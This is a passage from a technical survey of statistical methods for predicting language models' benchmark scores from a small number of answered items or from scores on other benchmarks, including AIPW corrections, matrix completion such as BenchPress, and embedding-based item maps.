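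A user deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task needs a prediction for that task, which a benchmark average doesn't provide. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) make this prediction without fitting a latent vector. They describe each model by its marks on about 100 reference items. A classifier takes those marks and the features of another item, and outputs the probability that the model will succeed on that item. The classifier is trained on results from other models, so it can be applied to a new model as soon as that model has answered the reference items.

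One useful set of features was the similarity between the new item's text embedding and each reference item's. With these, the classifier can learn that a model that failed similar questions will probably fail the new one. Unlike *tinyBenchmarks*, the classifier needs no recorded answers to the new item.

The tests used 30 models on 4,285 items from HELM-Lite, a reduced version of HELM, and 14 OpenAI models on 37,529 reasoning items. When the new items came from the same datasets as the training items, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on thousands of the target model's own answers. Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 reference items, and randomly chosen items worked about as well as those picked by clustering or factor analysis. All the predictors were much weaker on kinds of task missing from the training data, even those trained on the target's own answers, so collecting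 more of its answers would not have solved the problem.

In the OpenAI collection, the target models were all versions of GPT-4, while the classifier learned from GPT-3.5 and older models. Pacchiardi and colleagues found a good AUC there, but AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate for stronger models. A classifier could give GPT-4 probabilities that are far too low on every item and still have a high AUC, as long as it gave the easier items higher probabilities. Its estimate of GPT-4's average score would then be badly wrong.

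### Treating the problem as regression

If the aim is a benchmark score, a regression can predict it directly, without predicting the individual items. The regression learns a weight for each chosen item from the reference models, whose full scores and marks on those items are known. Applying the weights to the new model's marks gives its predicted score. Ridge regression is a common choice because it penalizes large weights, which is necessary when there are nearly as many chosen items as reference models.

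*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared this approach with ten others on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Most of the benchmarks test language, but the set includes ImageNet, an image-recognition test. In the first experiment, a random 75% of the models served as reference models and the other 25% were targets, each with 50 answers. Zhang and colleagues repeated this 100 times.

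The plain average of 50 random marks was off by 4.8 percentage points. Ridge regression on the same kind of random sample was off by 2.9 points, and it reduced the error by an average of 37% across benchmarks. gp-IRT reduced the error by 30%. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the one that worked best on the reference models reduced it by 42%, only slightly more than using the first sample drawn. Zhang and colleagues concluded that choosing items carefully matters much less than learning how the marks relate to the full score.

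They also wrote that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many answers. Their own averaged results don't support this for small samples. The plain average with 100 answers was off by 3.3 points, which is worse than ridge regression with 50. The claim is closer to the truth for larger samples, since the plain average with 200 answers and ridge regression with 100 were both off by 2.1 points.

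#### Better items and better regressions

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) takes the regression view further and argues that the choice of items does matter. Each item is a possible input to the regression, and statisticians already have good methods for choosing inputs. The paper uses one called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

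The procedure starts with the item whose marks have the most mutual information with the reference models' full scores. At each later step, it divides each remaining item's mutual information with the full scores by its average mutual information with the items already chosen, then adds the item with the highest ratio. An item that strong models solve and weak ones fail is a good candidate, but a second item with the same pattern of marks adds little.

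Bowyer and colleagues predict the score with kernel ridge regression, which uses pairs of marks as well as individual ones. Solving two particular items may indicate a higher score than adding their separate weights would give.

They tested the combination on seven Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, with 30 reference models and a tenth of the items. The average error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for gp-IRT, 1.9 for ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random samples and 2.8 for the plain average. The method put 8% of pairs of target models in the wrong order, and the plain average of random items about 12%. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the choice of items, since a plain average of the marks on the mRMR items ranked the models as well as the kernel regression did.

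These figures can't be compared with the 50-answer results, because a tenth of a 12,000-item benchmark is 1,200 answers. Bowyer and colleagues also chose their reference models to cover the full range of scores. With only 15 reference models, mRMR did not reliably identify the informative items, and gp-IRT could have lower errors.

*SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict a model's full score from its marks on a few chosen items. To choose them, it repeatedly drops the item that matters least to the network's prediction and adds the one whose marks best match the network's remaining errors. On MMLU, its average error was 1.7 points with 20 items and 0.8 with 100, compared with 5.9 and 2.2 for gp-IRT.

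### When the new model is stronger than the reference models

All these gains depend on reference models that resemble the target. Evaluators often want to measure a model because it may be better than any earlier one, so in a second experiment Zhang and colleagues used the weakest half of the models on each benchmark as reference models and the top 30% as targets. The table gives the average error of all 11 methods in percentage points, with 50 answers per target.

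| Method | How it works | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | Average of random marks | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge, random items | Regression on random marks | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Ridge, best of 10,000 samples | Regression on the sample that works best for reference models | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | Regression that selects its own items | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Double-Optimize | Joint search for items and weights | 3.0 | 8.2 |
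| Principal component analysis | Low-rank completion of the table | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Anchor points, weighted | Clustered items, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points, predictor | Clustered items, linear regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| p-IRT | Factor model fills in the other items | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| gp-IRT | p-IRT mixed with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | Sample mean with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

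The sample mean doesn't use the reference models, so its error hardly changes. Ridge regression goes from one of the best methods to one of the worst, with an error about three times that of the sample mean. Only AIPW (explained in the next part) still has a lower average error than the sample mean.

Part of the reason is that regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the models it was fitted to. Suppose the reference models' true scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The average of 50 random marks has sampling noise of about 0.07, so some of the spread in the observed averages is luck, and the best prediction moves only about 0.56 of the way from 0.45 to the observed average. This reduces noise for models similar to the reference models, but a target with a true score of 0.80 would get a prediction of about 0.65, even if its sample average were exactly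 right.

The pull weakens as the sample grows, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that with 200 answers, ridge regression was still off by 11.1 points, while the sample mean was off by 2.0. Another likely cause is that the regression's weights reflect which items separated weak models from one another. A strong model may solve nearly all of those items and differ from other strong models on items that the regression gave little weight.

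The IRT estimators do better, perhaps because they can assign a new model a higher ability than any reference model has. gp-IRT is also partly an average of the model's actual scores. But neither estimator beats the sample mean here.

Bowyer and colleagues confirmed the failure in 2026. They drew 30 reference models from the bottom half of each leaderboard and tested on the top 30%, again using a tenth of the items. Their own method's average error rose from 1.5 to 10.5 points. The sample mean was off by 3.1 points and AIPW by 2.9, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. When they drew the reference models from the bottom 70%, which leaves no gap below the targets, their method was still off by 7.6 points. Their data came from the collection that Zhang and colleagues had prepared, so the check used different methods and sample sizes but no new data.

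The predictions were too low, and the mRMR method now also put about 24% of pairs of target models in the wrong order, twice the rate of the sample mean. Adding a constant to every prediction would not correct these ordering errors.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested their method on models after excluding all other models from the same developer from the reference set. For five such families, including Qwen and Llama, the method's root-mean-square error stayed at 1.9 points, the same as for randomly chosen targets. An unfamiliar developer is therefore a much smaller problem than a level of ability outside the range of the reference models.

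### Correcting the sample mean

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) fits a separate regression for each target model, with the answered items as training examples, whereas ordinary ridge regression treats each reference model as one training example and learns to predict full scores. The AIPW regression predicts the target's mark on an item from the reference models' marks on that item. If the target tends to solve the same items as reference model A, for example, the regression will give A a large weight.

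The estimate itself follows from splitting the full score into two parts:

full score = (n/N) × mean mark on answered items + (1 − n/N) × mean mark on unanswered items

The last mean is unknown. p-IRT replaces it with the mean prediction on the unanswered items. AIPW does too, but first checks the predictions against the real marks on the answered items. There the average shortfall is the sample mean minus the mean prediction. AIPW assumes that the predictions have the same average shortfall on the unanswered items and adds it to them. After collecting terms, we get:

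AIPW = sample mean + (1 − n/N) × (mean prediction on unanswered items − mean prediction on answered items)

Suppose a benchmark has N = 1,000 items and a model answers n = 50 of them, with a sample mean of 0.60. The mean prediction is 0.55 on the unanswered items and 0.62 on the answered ones. The AIPW estimate is 0.60 + 0.95 × (0.55 − 0.62), or about 0.53. It is lower than the sample mean because the 50 answered items appear easier than the rest, based on the predictions. Using the predictions for the unanswered items without a correction would give 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.55.

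#### Why a poor predictor does little harm

If the predictor is 0.2 too high on every item, the mean predictions for the answered and unanswered items are both 0.2 too high, and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Errors that vary from item to item don't cancel exactly. But if the evaluator picked the answered items at random, the two mean predictions approach the same value as the samples grow, however bad the predictor is. The correction then shrinks towards zero, and the estimate approaches the true score along with the sample mean, which makes it a consistent estimator.

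The guarantee depends on choosing the items at random. If the evaluator picks medium-difficulty items, for example, the two mean predictions can differ systematically, and a bad predictor can cause an error that more answers won't remove. Fitting the predictor on the same answers that AIPW uses to check it also adds a small bias, because the predictor will match those answers too closely.

A better predictor makes the estimate less noisy. Zhang and colleagues give the largest possible proportional reduction in variance as ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real marks, so there is no reduction if ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.5 in the example above, the variance falls by at most 24% and the typical error by about 13%.

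The results fit this account. With 50 answers, AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar models and by 13% for stronger ones, where it beat the sample mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 answers, the reductions were 12% and 2%. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 answers had a lower average error than the sample mean with 100, but it did worse on the target models whose pattern of successes least resembled that of the reference models.

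#### A dispute about the size of the gain

In *BayesAME*, Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) present their results as overturning the scepticism of Zhang and colleagues. Their method groups items on which the reference models have identical patterns of marks and estimates the target's ability on each group. It starts by assuming that the target will do about as well on a group as the reference models did on average, and that it will perform similarly on groups with similar patterns. It then revises those estimates using the target's answers. If nearly every item has its own pattern, the method next picks the item that should most reduce its uncertainty about the full score. Otherwise it picks at random. It stops when the estimate has settled and the uncertainty is below a limit the user sets.

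To test the methods on stronger models, Cordero Encinar and colleagues took the ten best models on each benchmark as targets, discarded the next 20%, and drew reference models from the rest. In all 12 comparisons, which covered seven benchmarks, BayesAME and a Bayesian version of AIPW beat the sample mean, while Bayesian ridge regression and IRT did worse than it. BayesAME's error was 10% to 31% lower than the sample mean's with right-or-wrong marks, and 29% to 50% lower with graded marks, which were mostly the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

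The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that AIPW usually beats the sample mean for stronger targets while regression and IRT do not, and the new results match theirs on regression and IRT. In four of the six comparisons with right-or-wrong marks, BayesAME chose its items at random for the stronger targets, and its estimate then has the same form as AIPW with a different predictor. The new evidence for choosing items deliberately comes mainly from graded marks, which evaluators can use only if they have access to the model's probabilities. The error measure covers every sample size up to the full benchmark and gives more weight to the larger ones, so it doesn't show how much an evaluator would gain with 50 answers.

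For a model that may be stronger than all the reference models, the safest approach is to pick items at random and use AIPW or a similar correction, though the gain over a simple average may be small. When the reference models cover the new model's likely range, as they do for checkpoints of a model in training or minor variants of known models, regression on well-chosen items is much more accurate.

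### A model that has answered nothing

With no answers at all, the logistic regression has no data, and the ability has to come from outside the table. Truong and colleagues predict it from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. They assume a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of compute:

θ = κ₀ + κ₁ log(compute)

They choose the κ₀ and κ₁ that make the recorded answers most probable, given item difficulties from an earlier fit. They can then estimate θ for a new model from its compute figure alone, and use the Rasch formula to turn θ into the probability of a correct answer to each item.

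Truong and colleagues found compute figures for 67 models, fitted the line on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The AUC was 0.84 on the training data and 0.82 on models and questions they had kept out of the fit. They had obtained a similar AUC, 0.83, for hidden cells when they estimated each model's ability from its own answers.

The figure is weaker evidence about new models than it looks, because it pools many items and item difficulty probably accounts for much of it. A model-ranking AUC would be a better test of whether compute predicts ability. The main text also doesn't explain where the difficulties of the held-out questions came from. If they came from other models' answers, the result applies to new models on known items and not to new items.

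Only 67 of the 172 models had a compute figure, and developers of closed models often keep theirs private. The formula also gives two models trained with the same compute the same ability, even if one had better data or further training for a special purpose. Truong and colleagues estimated the abilities of four versions of GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark, and got values from −0.63 to 0.99. If the four versions share most of their original training, as their name suggests, compute would predict almost the same ability for all of them.

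## Predicting a whole benchmark score from results on other benchmarks

Most new models are released with scores on some benchmarks but not others. Suppose model D has published scores in mathematics and coding, but nobody has run it on a certain science benchmark. D's published scores show roughly how strong it is, and other models' scores on the science benchmark show how hard that benchmark is. Researchers can combine the two in a score matrix, much as item-level factor models do with single questions, except that each cell holds an average, usually between 0 and 100, instead of a 0 or a 1.

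In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye and colleagues trained predictors on records from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The best predictor accounted for over 95% of the variation in scores it had not seen. In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024), Qiyuan Zhang and colleagues predicted language models' scores with methods used to recommend films. Both studies used scores from earlier generations of models.

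### How BenchPress fills the table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed BenchPress to work with whatever scores a model already has. They built it on their public matrix of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. BenchPress fills in the missing scores in four steps.

BenchPress first applies the logit transform, ln(s/(100 − s)), to each percentage score s. Strong models bunch together near the top of an easy benchmark, and the logit spreads their scores out. The gap between 50 and 55 becomes 0.20, while the gap between 90 and 95 becomes 0.75. A few benchmarks use other scales, such as the Codeforces rating for competitive programming, and BenchPress leaves those scores unchanged.

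The second step standardizes each benchmark's recorded scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the models tested on that benchmark.

The third step fits a factor model to the standardized values:

predicted value = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u·v

The model offset is the model's average minus the overall mean, and the benchmark offset is defined the same way for the benchmark. Standardization sets every benchmark's mean to zero, so the formula reduces to the model's average plus u·v. u and v have two entries each, and their dot product accounts for what the averages miss, such as a model being better at coding than its overall level suggests.

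BenchPress finds the vectors by alternating least squares, which solves for the model vectors and the benchmark vectors in turn, like the alternating fit for items. It minimizes the squared error on the filled cells plus 0.1 times the sum of all the squared vector entries. The final prediction averages ten fits with different random starts.

The last step reverses the first two. Suppose a benchmark has a mean logit of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a model's standardized scores average 0.8. If u = (1.0, 0.5) and v = (0.4, −0.2), their dot product is 0.3 and the predicted standardized score is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The predicted logit is then 0.4 + 1.1 × 1.0 = 1.5, which corresponds to a score of 82. Without the dot product, the predicted score would be 77.

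In the completed table, the main direction of variation is general capability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise together along it, from Llama 3.2 1B near the bottom to GPT-5.5 at the top. The second direction separates coding and long-document tasks from web search and competition mathematics. A model's position on it does not follow its overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5.

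Some of the evidence for stopping at two dimensions is weak. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in every complete block of the table they examined, but a block with 13 benchmarks has only six models, and five factors can describe any six centred rows perfectly. Stronger evidence is that errors in predicting hidden scores were lowest at rank 2. This was still true in logit space when they removed the 17 newest models from the training data and predicted each one separately, using the older models and some of its own scores.

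### How far off the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by repeatedly hiding some of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest. Its median error was 4.6 points, while predicting each benchmark's mean score was off by about 10 points. Several regression methods were as accurate as BenchPress, but they made no prediction for at least 14% of the hidden scores because too few models had taken the same pairs of benchmarks.

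The result also holds on other data. An August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks gave a median error of 4.4 points. The error was 2.9 points both on a matrix built from HELM and on one built from the Every Eval Ever store, while predicting each benchmark's median gave errors of 4.1 and 7.0 points, respectively.

Whether 4.6 points is good enough depends on the decision. The completed table ordered pairs of models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 84% of the time across all pairs that were not tied. It recovered only 72% of the models in the true top tenth of a typical benchmark, so it is a weak guide to which of the leading models is best.

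A language model can also predict missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and those of the five most similar models, and asked it for the missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt included the real names of models and benchmarks. When they replaced the names with neutral labels, the error rose to 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. The names therefore provide useful information that the table lacks, though GPT-5.5 may have just remembered some of the published scores.

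#### Choosing which benchmarks to run

Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for a small set of benchmarks that best predicts scores on the rest, which would help an evaluator who can't afford to run them all. They added one benchmark at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the error. The best five they found were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. A set restricted to cheap benchmarks had a median error of 4.55 points.

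These figures make the method look more accurate than it is. The calculation counts the probe scores as predictions with zero error, and with five probes and 84 models, they could make up to 16% of all the scores. In that case, the reported median would be at about the 40th percentile of errors on the scores the method actually predicted. The search also chose the probes using the same matrix it tested them on, so the error would probably be larger for a new set of models.

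Counting revealed scores as errors of zero matters more in the test on new releases. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed some of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But if a model has 25 known scores, revealing ten makes 40% of the errors zero, and the median is then about the 17th percentile of the errors on the 15 scores that BenchPress had to predict. Some of the apparent improvement from five scores to ten therefore comes from the counting. The counting barely affects the median error with one revealed score, which is hardly better than the error from predicting the benchmark's mean.

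### When to trust a prediction

BenchPress also estimates how far off each prediction is likely to be. A small second model learns to do this from cells whose true scores are known. It considers how widely the predictions of several completion methods differ for the same cell, and how much data surrounds the cell, including the number of scores in its row and column and how closely the nearest model and benchmark track the target.

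The check works fairly well as a filter. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions it rated safest, and 3.1 points among the safest 60%. An evaluator could accept the safest predictions and spend the budget on running the benchmarks for the rest.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed parts of the table to see which data the predictions depend on. Errors rose when they deleted the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the target benchmark, but deleting all the benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference. Errors also rose when they removed the models most similar to the target model, while removing other models from the same developer had an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Predictions for the newest third of the models were worse when BenchPress learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third.

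Some of those correlations are based on very few models. Scores on GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have taken both. All five are frontier models, and the strongest overall tends to score highest on both tests.

BenchPress fails on a model with no close neighbour in the table. It describes each model with two numbers, which can capture only patterns of strength that other models share, so it cannot predict a weakness that only one model has. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the typical error was about 40 times as large for the hardest model to predict as for the easiest. They suggest adding facts about a model's size, architecture and training data, which might locate an unusual model relative to the others before it has any scores.

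A model stronger than every other model in the table is one such case, and regression from items fails there too. For that case, Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues (2024), which calculate a few capability measures from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones. This method needs nearly complete data on the fixed set, and its median error on the sparse public matrix was 5.9 points at best.

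### Problems with public scores

#### Different test conditions

Scores on the same benchmark may not be directly comparable, because developers and outside testers use different prompts, reasoning budgets, software and versions of the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that randomness in a model's answers can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that changing the testing software can move it by more than 5. A median error of 4.6 points is therefore not far above the noise in the data, and a better algorithm may not reduce it much.

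When sources disagreed about a score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept the one from the developer's release announcement if there was one. They acknowledge that developers' figures may be too favourable. It is unclear how much of the table this affects, because they write in one place that about half the scores come from outside the model's developer and in another that about four in five come from the developer's own materials. A prediction from this table estimates the publicly reported score, which could differ from the result of a controlled test.

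#### Gaps that follow a pattern

The pattern of missing scores is harder to deal with. Before filtering, the collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the possible scores were available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. Their tests can hide only published scores that remain after this filtering, while the scores that are actually missing are often for models and benchmarks with fewer results. Stricter filters lowered the median error to as little as 3.8 points, and using no filter raised it to 4.9, which suggests that having fewer scores reduces accuracy somewhat.

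Selective testing also distorts the model offset, because a model's standardized average compares it only with models that were tested on the same benchmarks. A frontier model tested mainly on new, difficult benchmarks is compared with other frontier models, so its average can be close to zero. A small model tested only alongside other small models can also have an average close to zero. The product u·v then has to recover the difference in strength between the two models. This may partly explain why the model's average alone was a poor predictor, with a median error of about 8 points.

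The worst case is when developers leave out benchmarks on which a model does poorly, because predictions of the missing scores will then tend to be too high. Testing the method by hiding published scores and predicting them cannot detect this error, since the low scores were never published. Helm and colleagues point out that the choice of benchmarks depends on the developer, the release date and the expected performance, and they leave the problem to future work.

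### Using the text of the answers

Two models with the same average score may give quite different answers, and models that give similar answers probably have similar strengths. Helm and colleagues introduced the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), which calculates a position for each model from the text of its stored answers.

Earlier versions of this approach compared two models only on questions that both had answered, and in scattered data there may be none. PKPS compares answers to similar questions as well. It converts every question and every answer to a text embedding, then calculates an affinity between models i and i′:

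A(i, i′) = Σⱼ Σₗ k_Q(qⱼ, qₗ) k_R(rᵢⱼ, rᵢ′ₗ) / Σⱼ Σₗ k_Q(qⱼ, qₗ)

Here j runs over the questions that model i answered and l over those that model i′ answered. The embedding of question j is qⱼ, and rᵢⱼ is the embedding of model i's answer to it. The function k_Q measures how similar two questions are, from 1 for identical questions down towards 0, and k_R measures how similar two answers are. The affinity is the average similarity between the two models' answers, with the most weight on pairs of answers to similar questions.

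Suppose model A answered questions 1 and 2, and model B answered only question 3. Question 3 has a similarity of 0.9 to question 1 and 0.1 to question 2. If B's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to A's first answer and 0.2 to A's second, the affinity is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.74. An unweighted average would be 0.5, because it counts the comparison with question 2 as much as the comparison with question 1, even though questions 2 and 3 are unrelated.

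The next step turns affinities into squared distances:

D² = A(i, i) + A(i′, i′) − 2A(i, i′)

Classical multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then finds coordinates that reproduce those distances as closely as possible, like redrawing a map from a table of distances between cities. Helm and colleagues use eight coordinates per model. To predict a missing score, they find the five nearest models that have a score on that task and average their results, giving closer models more weight. Before averaging, they apply the same logit and standardization as BenchPress and subtract the same offsets, so PKPS differs from BenchPress only in replacing u·v with the neighbours' weighted average.

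#### Results on two collections

Helm and colleagues tested PKPS on two complete sets of scores, from which they removed some scores to predict. One set covers 93 models on 18 tasks from HELM, including mathematics, translation, medicine and law. The other covers 45 models on 16 tasks from the Every Eval Ever store. When predicting a model's score, they excluded other models from the same developer. The table gives mean absolute errors for scores between 0 and 1, so 0.10 is 10 points. The low-rank method in the table is the BenchPress recipe.

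| Available data | HELM, low-rank | HELM, PKPS | Every Eval Ever, low-rank | Every Eval Ever, PKPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, half the cells | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.070 |
| 10 models, half the cells | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.081 |
| 10 models, a fifth of the cells | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.144 | 0.108 |

With 93 models on HELM, using the text of the answers barely improved the predictions. Even a weighted mixture of the two methods reached only 0.100, and it beat low-rank completion on nine of the 18 tasks. PKPS helped when there were few other models to learn from, but the sparse setting in the last row has only ten models, far fewer than most public collections.

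On the second collection, PKPS was clearly better at every size. This may be because all the answers in that collection are free text, while in HELM's medical and legal tasks the answers are a single letter or label, which reveals little about how a model works.

Both collections make the problem easier than predicting a score on an unfamiliar benchmark. The 16 tasks in the second collection come from only five benchmarks, and five of the tasks are difficulty levels of the same mathematics test. A model whose score on level 3 is hidden may well have visible answers on levels 2 and 4. Helm and colleagues also removed cells at random, so the tests don't show how well PKPS works when the gaps follow a pattern, as they do in public data.

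The main practical obstacle is that PKPS needs the answers themselves, and most leaderboards publish only scores. Where the answers exist, the extra cost is small. Embedding the 30,304 answers and 7,665 questions of the second collection cost less than $2.

The coordinates also help once the target model has answered a few benchmark items. With one answer per task on HELM, PKPS had an error of 0.137, compared with 0.292 for using that answer's score as the estimate. With eight answers per task, the plain average had a lower error than PKPS (0.092 against 0.109), and a mixture of the two had the lowest error, 0.073.

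### Completing the table with a correction

A completed table gives an estimate with no guarantee of accuracy. If the evaluator can run the target model on part of the benchmark, the real marks can correct the predictions. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) does this with a table of marks on single prompts instead of whole-benchmark scores. The table includes marks for some models, called anchors, on most prompts and for the target models on a random fraction of the prompts.

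CollabEval fills in the missing scores by low-rank completion, then applies a correction of the same form as AIPW, using the completed values as predictions. It divides the answered prompts into groups so that it never checks a prediction against a score that helped produce it. It hides all the target models' scores on one group, completes the table without them, and compares the predictions for that group with the real scores.

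When the targets had answered a small fraction of the prompts, CollabEval's confidence intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those from a plain average, across five datasets including MMLU and the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Narrowing an interval by 20% normally requires about 56% more answers. On one dataset, which tests whether answers match their cited sources, the reduction exceeded 30%. The intervals contained the true score close to 90% of the time, as intended, even when the anchors were the weakest models available, although those anchors produced wider intervals. CollabEval gives no estimate for a target that has answered no prompts, because it starts from the target's mean mark.

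### A completion model trained on invented tables

All the methods so far are fitted separately to each table. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, instead trained a neural network to complete tables in general. MatrixFormer has 78 million parameters and was trained on more than a million artificial tables with hidden entries, and it needs no further training to complete a new table. It treats each cell as a unit of input, and each of its eight layers passes information first between cells in the same row and then between cells in the same column. For each missing cell, it produces a probability distribution over possible values and uses the mean as its prediction.

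To test MatrixFormer on benchmark scores, Saha and colleagues held out a tenth of the models at a time, revealed their scores on up to 15 tasks and predicted the rest. They compared it with kernel ridge regression, which predicts each missing score from the revealed ones using the correlations between tasks. The errors below are for 15 selected tasks and are measured in standard deviations of each task's scores, so they cannot be compared with BenchPress's errors, which are in points.

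| Dataset | Size and share of cells filled | MatrixFormer | Kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged (nine collections) | 118 × 114, 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| BenchPress data, early version | 83 × 49, 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 263 × 56, 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU by subject | 5,452 × 57, 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer was better on the two sparse tables. On the BenchPress data, kernel ridge did about as badly as predicting each task's mean. With plenty of data, the simple regression was as good or slightly better. Saha and colleagues used the BenchPress data but did not run the BenchPress method, so nobody has yet shown whether it is more accurate than MatrixFormer.

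MatrixFormer may have an advantage when values are missing in a pattern, because in many of its training tables, whether a value was missing depended on the value itself. On 12 data tables from other fields, its error was 0.689 when values were missing at random, against 0.694 for the next best method. When whether a value was missing depended on the value itself, MatrixFormer's error was 1.536, against 1.952 for the next best method. Saha and colleagues did not run the same comparison on benchmark scores.

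### Why other models must have taken the benchmark

The four methods require different information about the target model, but all of them need other models' results on the benchmark being predicted.

| Method | Needed from the target model | Needed from other models on this benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | Scores on other benchmarks | Scores |
| PKPS | Answers to other tasks | Scores |
| MatrixFormer | Scores on other benchmarks | Scores |
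| CollabEval | Marks on some of this benchmark's prompts | Marks on its prompts |

In BenchPress, an empty column has no mean or standard deviation, so the last step cannot turn a standardized value back into a score. MatrixFormer standardizes columns in the same way. BenchPress also has no data for fitting the empty column's vector v, as with the vector of an item that nobody has answered. A column with few scores is also a problem, since errors rose clearly when Zeng and Papailiopoulos deleted three quarters of the scores available for fitting a benchmark.

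PKPS reads the questions, but it still needs other models' scores on the benchmark it is predicting. It uses the text only to decide which answers to compare when it places the models, and then averages the neighbouring models' scores on that benchmark. The regression in *EmbedLLM* from model vectors to benchmark scores has the same requirement. For a benchmark that no model has taken, a method would have to infer from the question text how hard the items are and which models they favour, instead of learning this from scores.

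## Computing an item's position from its text

A factor model cannot place item 4 of the invented table until some model has answered it. An item map instead calculates the item's position from its text embedding e, using a function g with adjustable weights:

v = g(e)

All items share the same g, so every recorded answer in the table helps fit g's weights. Once the weights are fitted, we can apply g to the embedding of item 4 to compute its position without any answers to that item.

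The fitting procedure hardly changes. The loss is still a sum over the filled cells, and each step still starts from the error p − y. In an ordinary fit, an error on item 1 moves only that item, but with an item map it changes the weights of g, which also moves other items, especially those with similar embeddings. Researchers usually train only g and the language models' vectors, leaving the embedding model unchanged, so training takes little computation. Zhuang and colleagues calculate that training on about 20,000 questions and 112 models takes roughly as much computation as running 60 short prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model.

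The tradeoff is that items' positions are no longer independent of each other. Two questions with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same position, even if the answers show that one is much harder. For example, changing a single number in an arithmetic problem could make it harder but might barely change its embedding.

### Three item maps

#### Difficulty as a weighted sum

The simplest design keeps the Rasch model and calculates only the difficulty from the text. Truong and colleagues call it amortized calibration. Calibration is the test designers' word for estimating item difficulties, and "amortized" means that the cost of fitting the map is spread over all the questions it will later be used on. The formulas are:

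b = w·e + b₀

p = σ(θ − b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and b₀ is a constant. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and item 4 has e = (0.8, 0.4). With w = (1.5, −0.5) and b₀ = 0.2, its difficulty is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. A model with ability 1 has a 0.45 chance of answering it correctly.

The real embeddings come from Llama-3-8B and have 4,096 numbers each. Truong and colleagues fit the weights with the same EM algorithm they use for ordinary difficulties. They fitted one map for each of their 22 datasets and one global map for all of them. The global map replaces 217,268 separate difficulties with 4,096 weights and a constant. They also put a short description of the dataset before each question when embedding it, so the global map can use the dataset's general difficulty as well as the question's wording.

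Because each language model still has a single ability score, this design predicts the same ranking of models on every item. The text affects only the item's predicted difficulty, which is the same for all models.

#### EmbedLLM

EmbedLLM calculates a whole vector from the text. It multiplies the 768-number question embedding by a table of weights W, which gives a vector v of the same length as the language model's vector u. It then multiplies u and v entry by entry, written u ⊙ v, and passes the result to a linear classifier:

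v = We

p = σ(w·(u ⊙ v) + β)

The classifier uses the same weights w and constant β for all models and items. With u = (1.0, −0.5) and v = (0.8, 0.4), the entry-by-entry product is (0.8, −0.2). If w = (1, 1) and β = −0.2, the logit is 0.4 and p is 0.60, as in the earlier example of multidimensional IRT.

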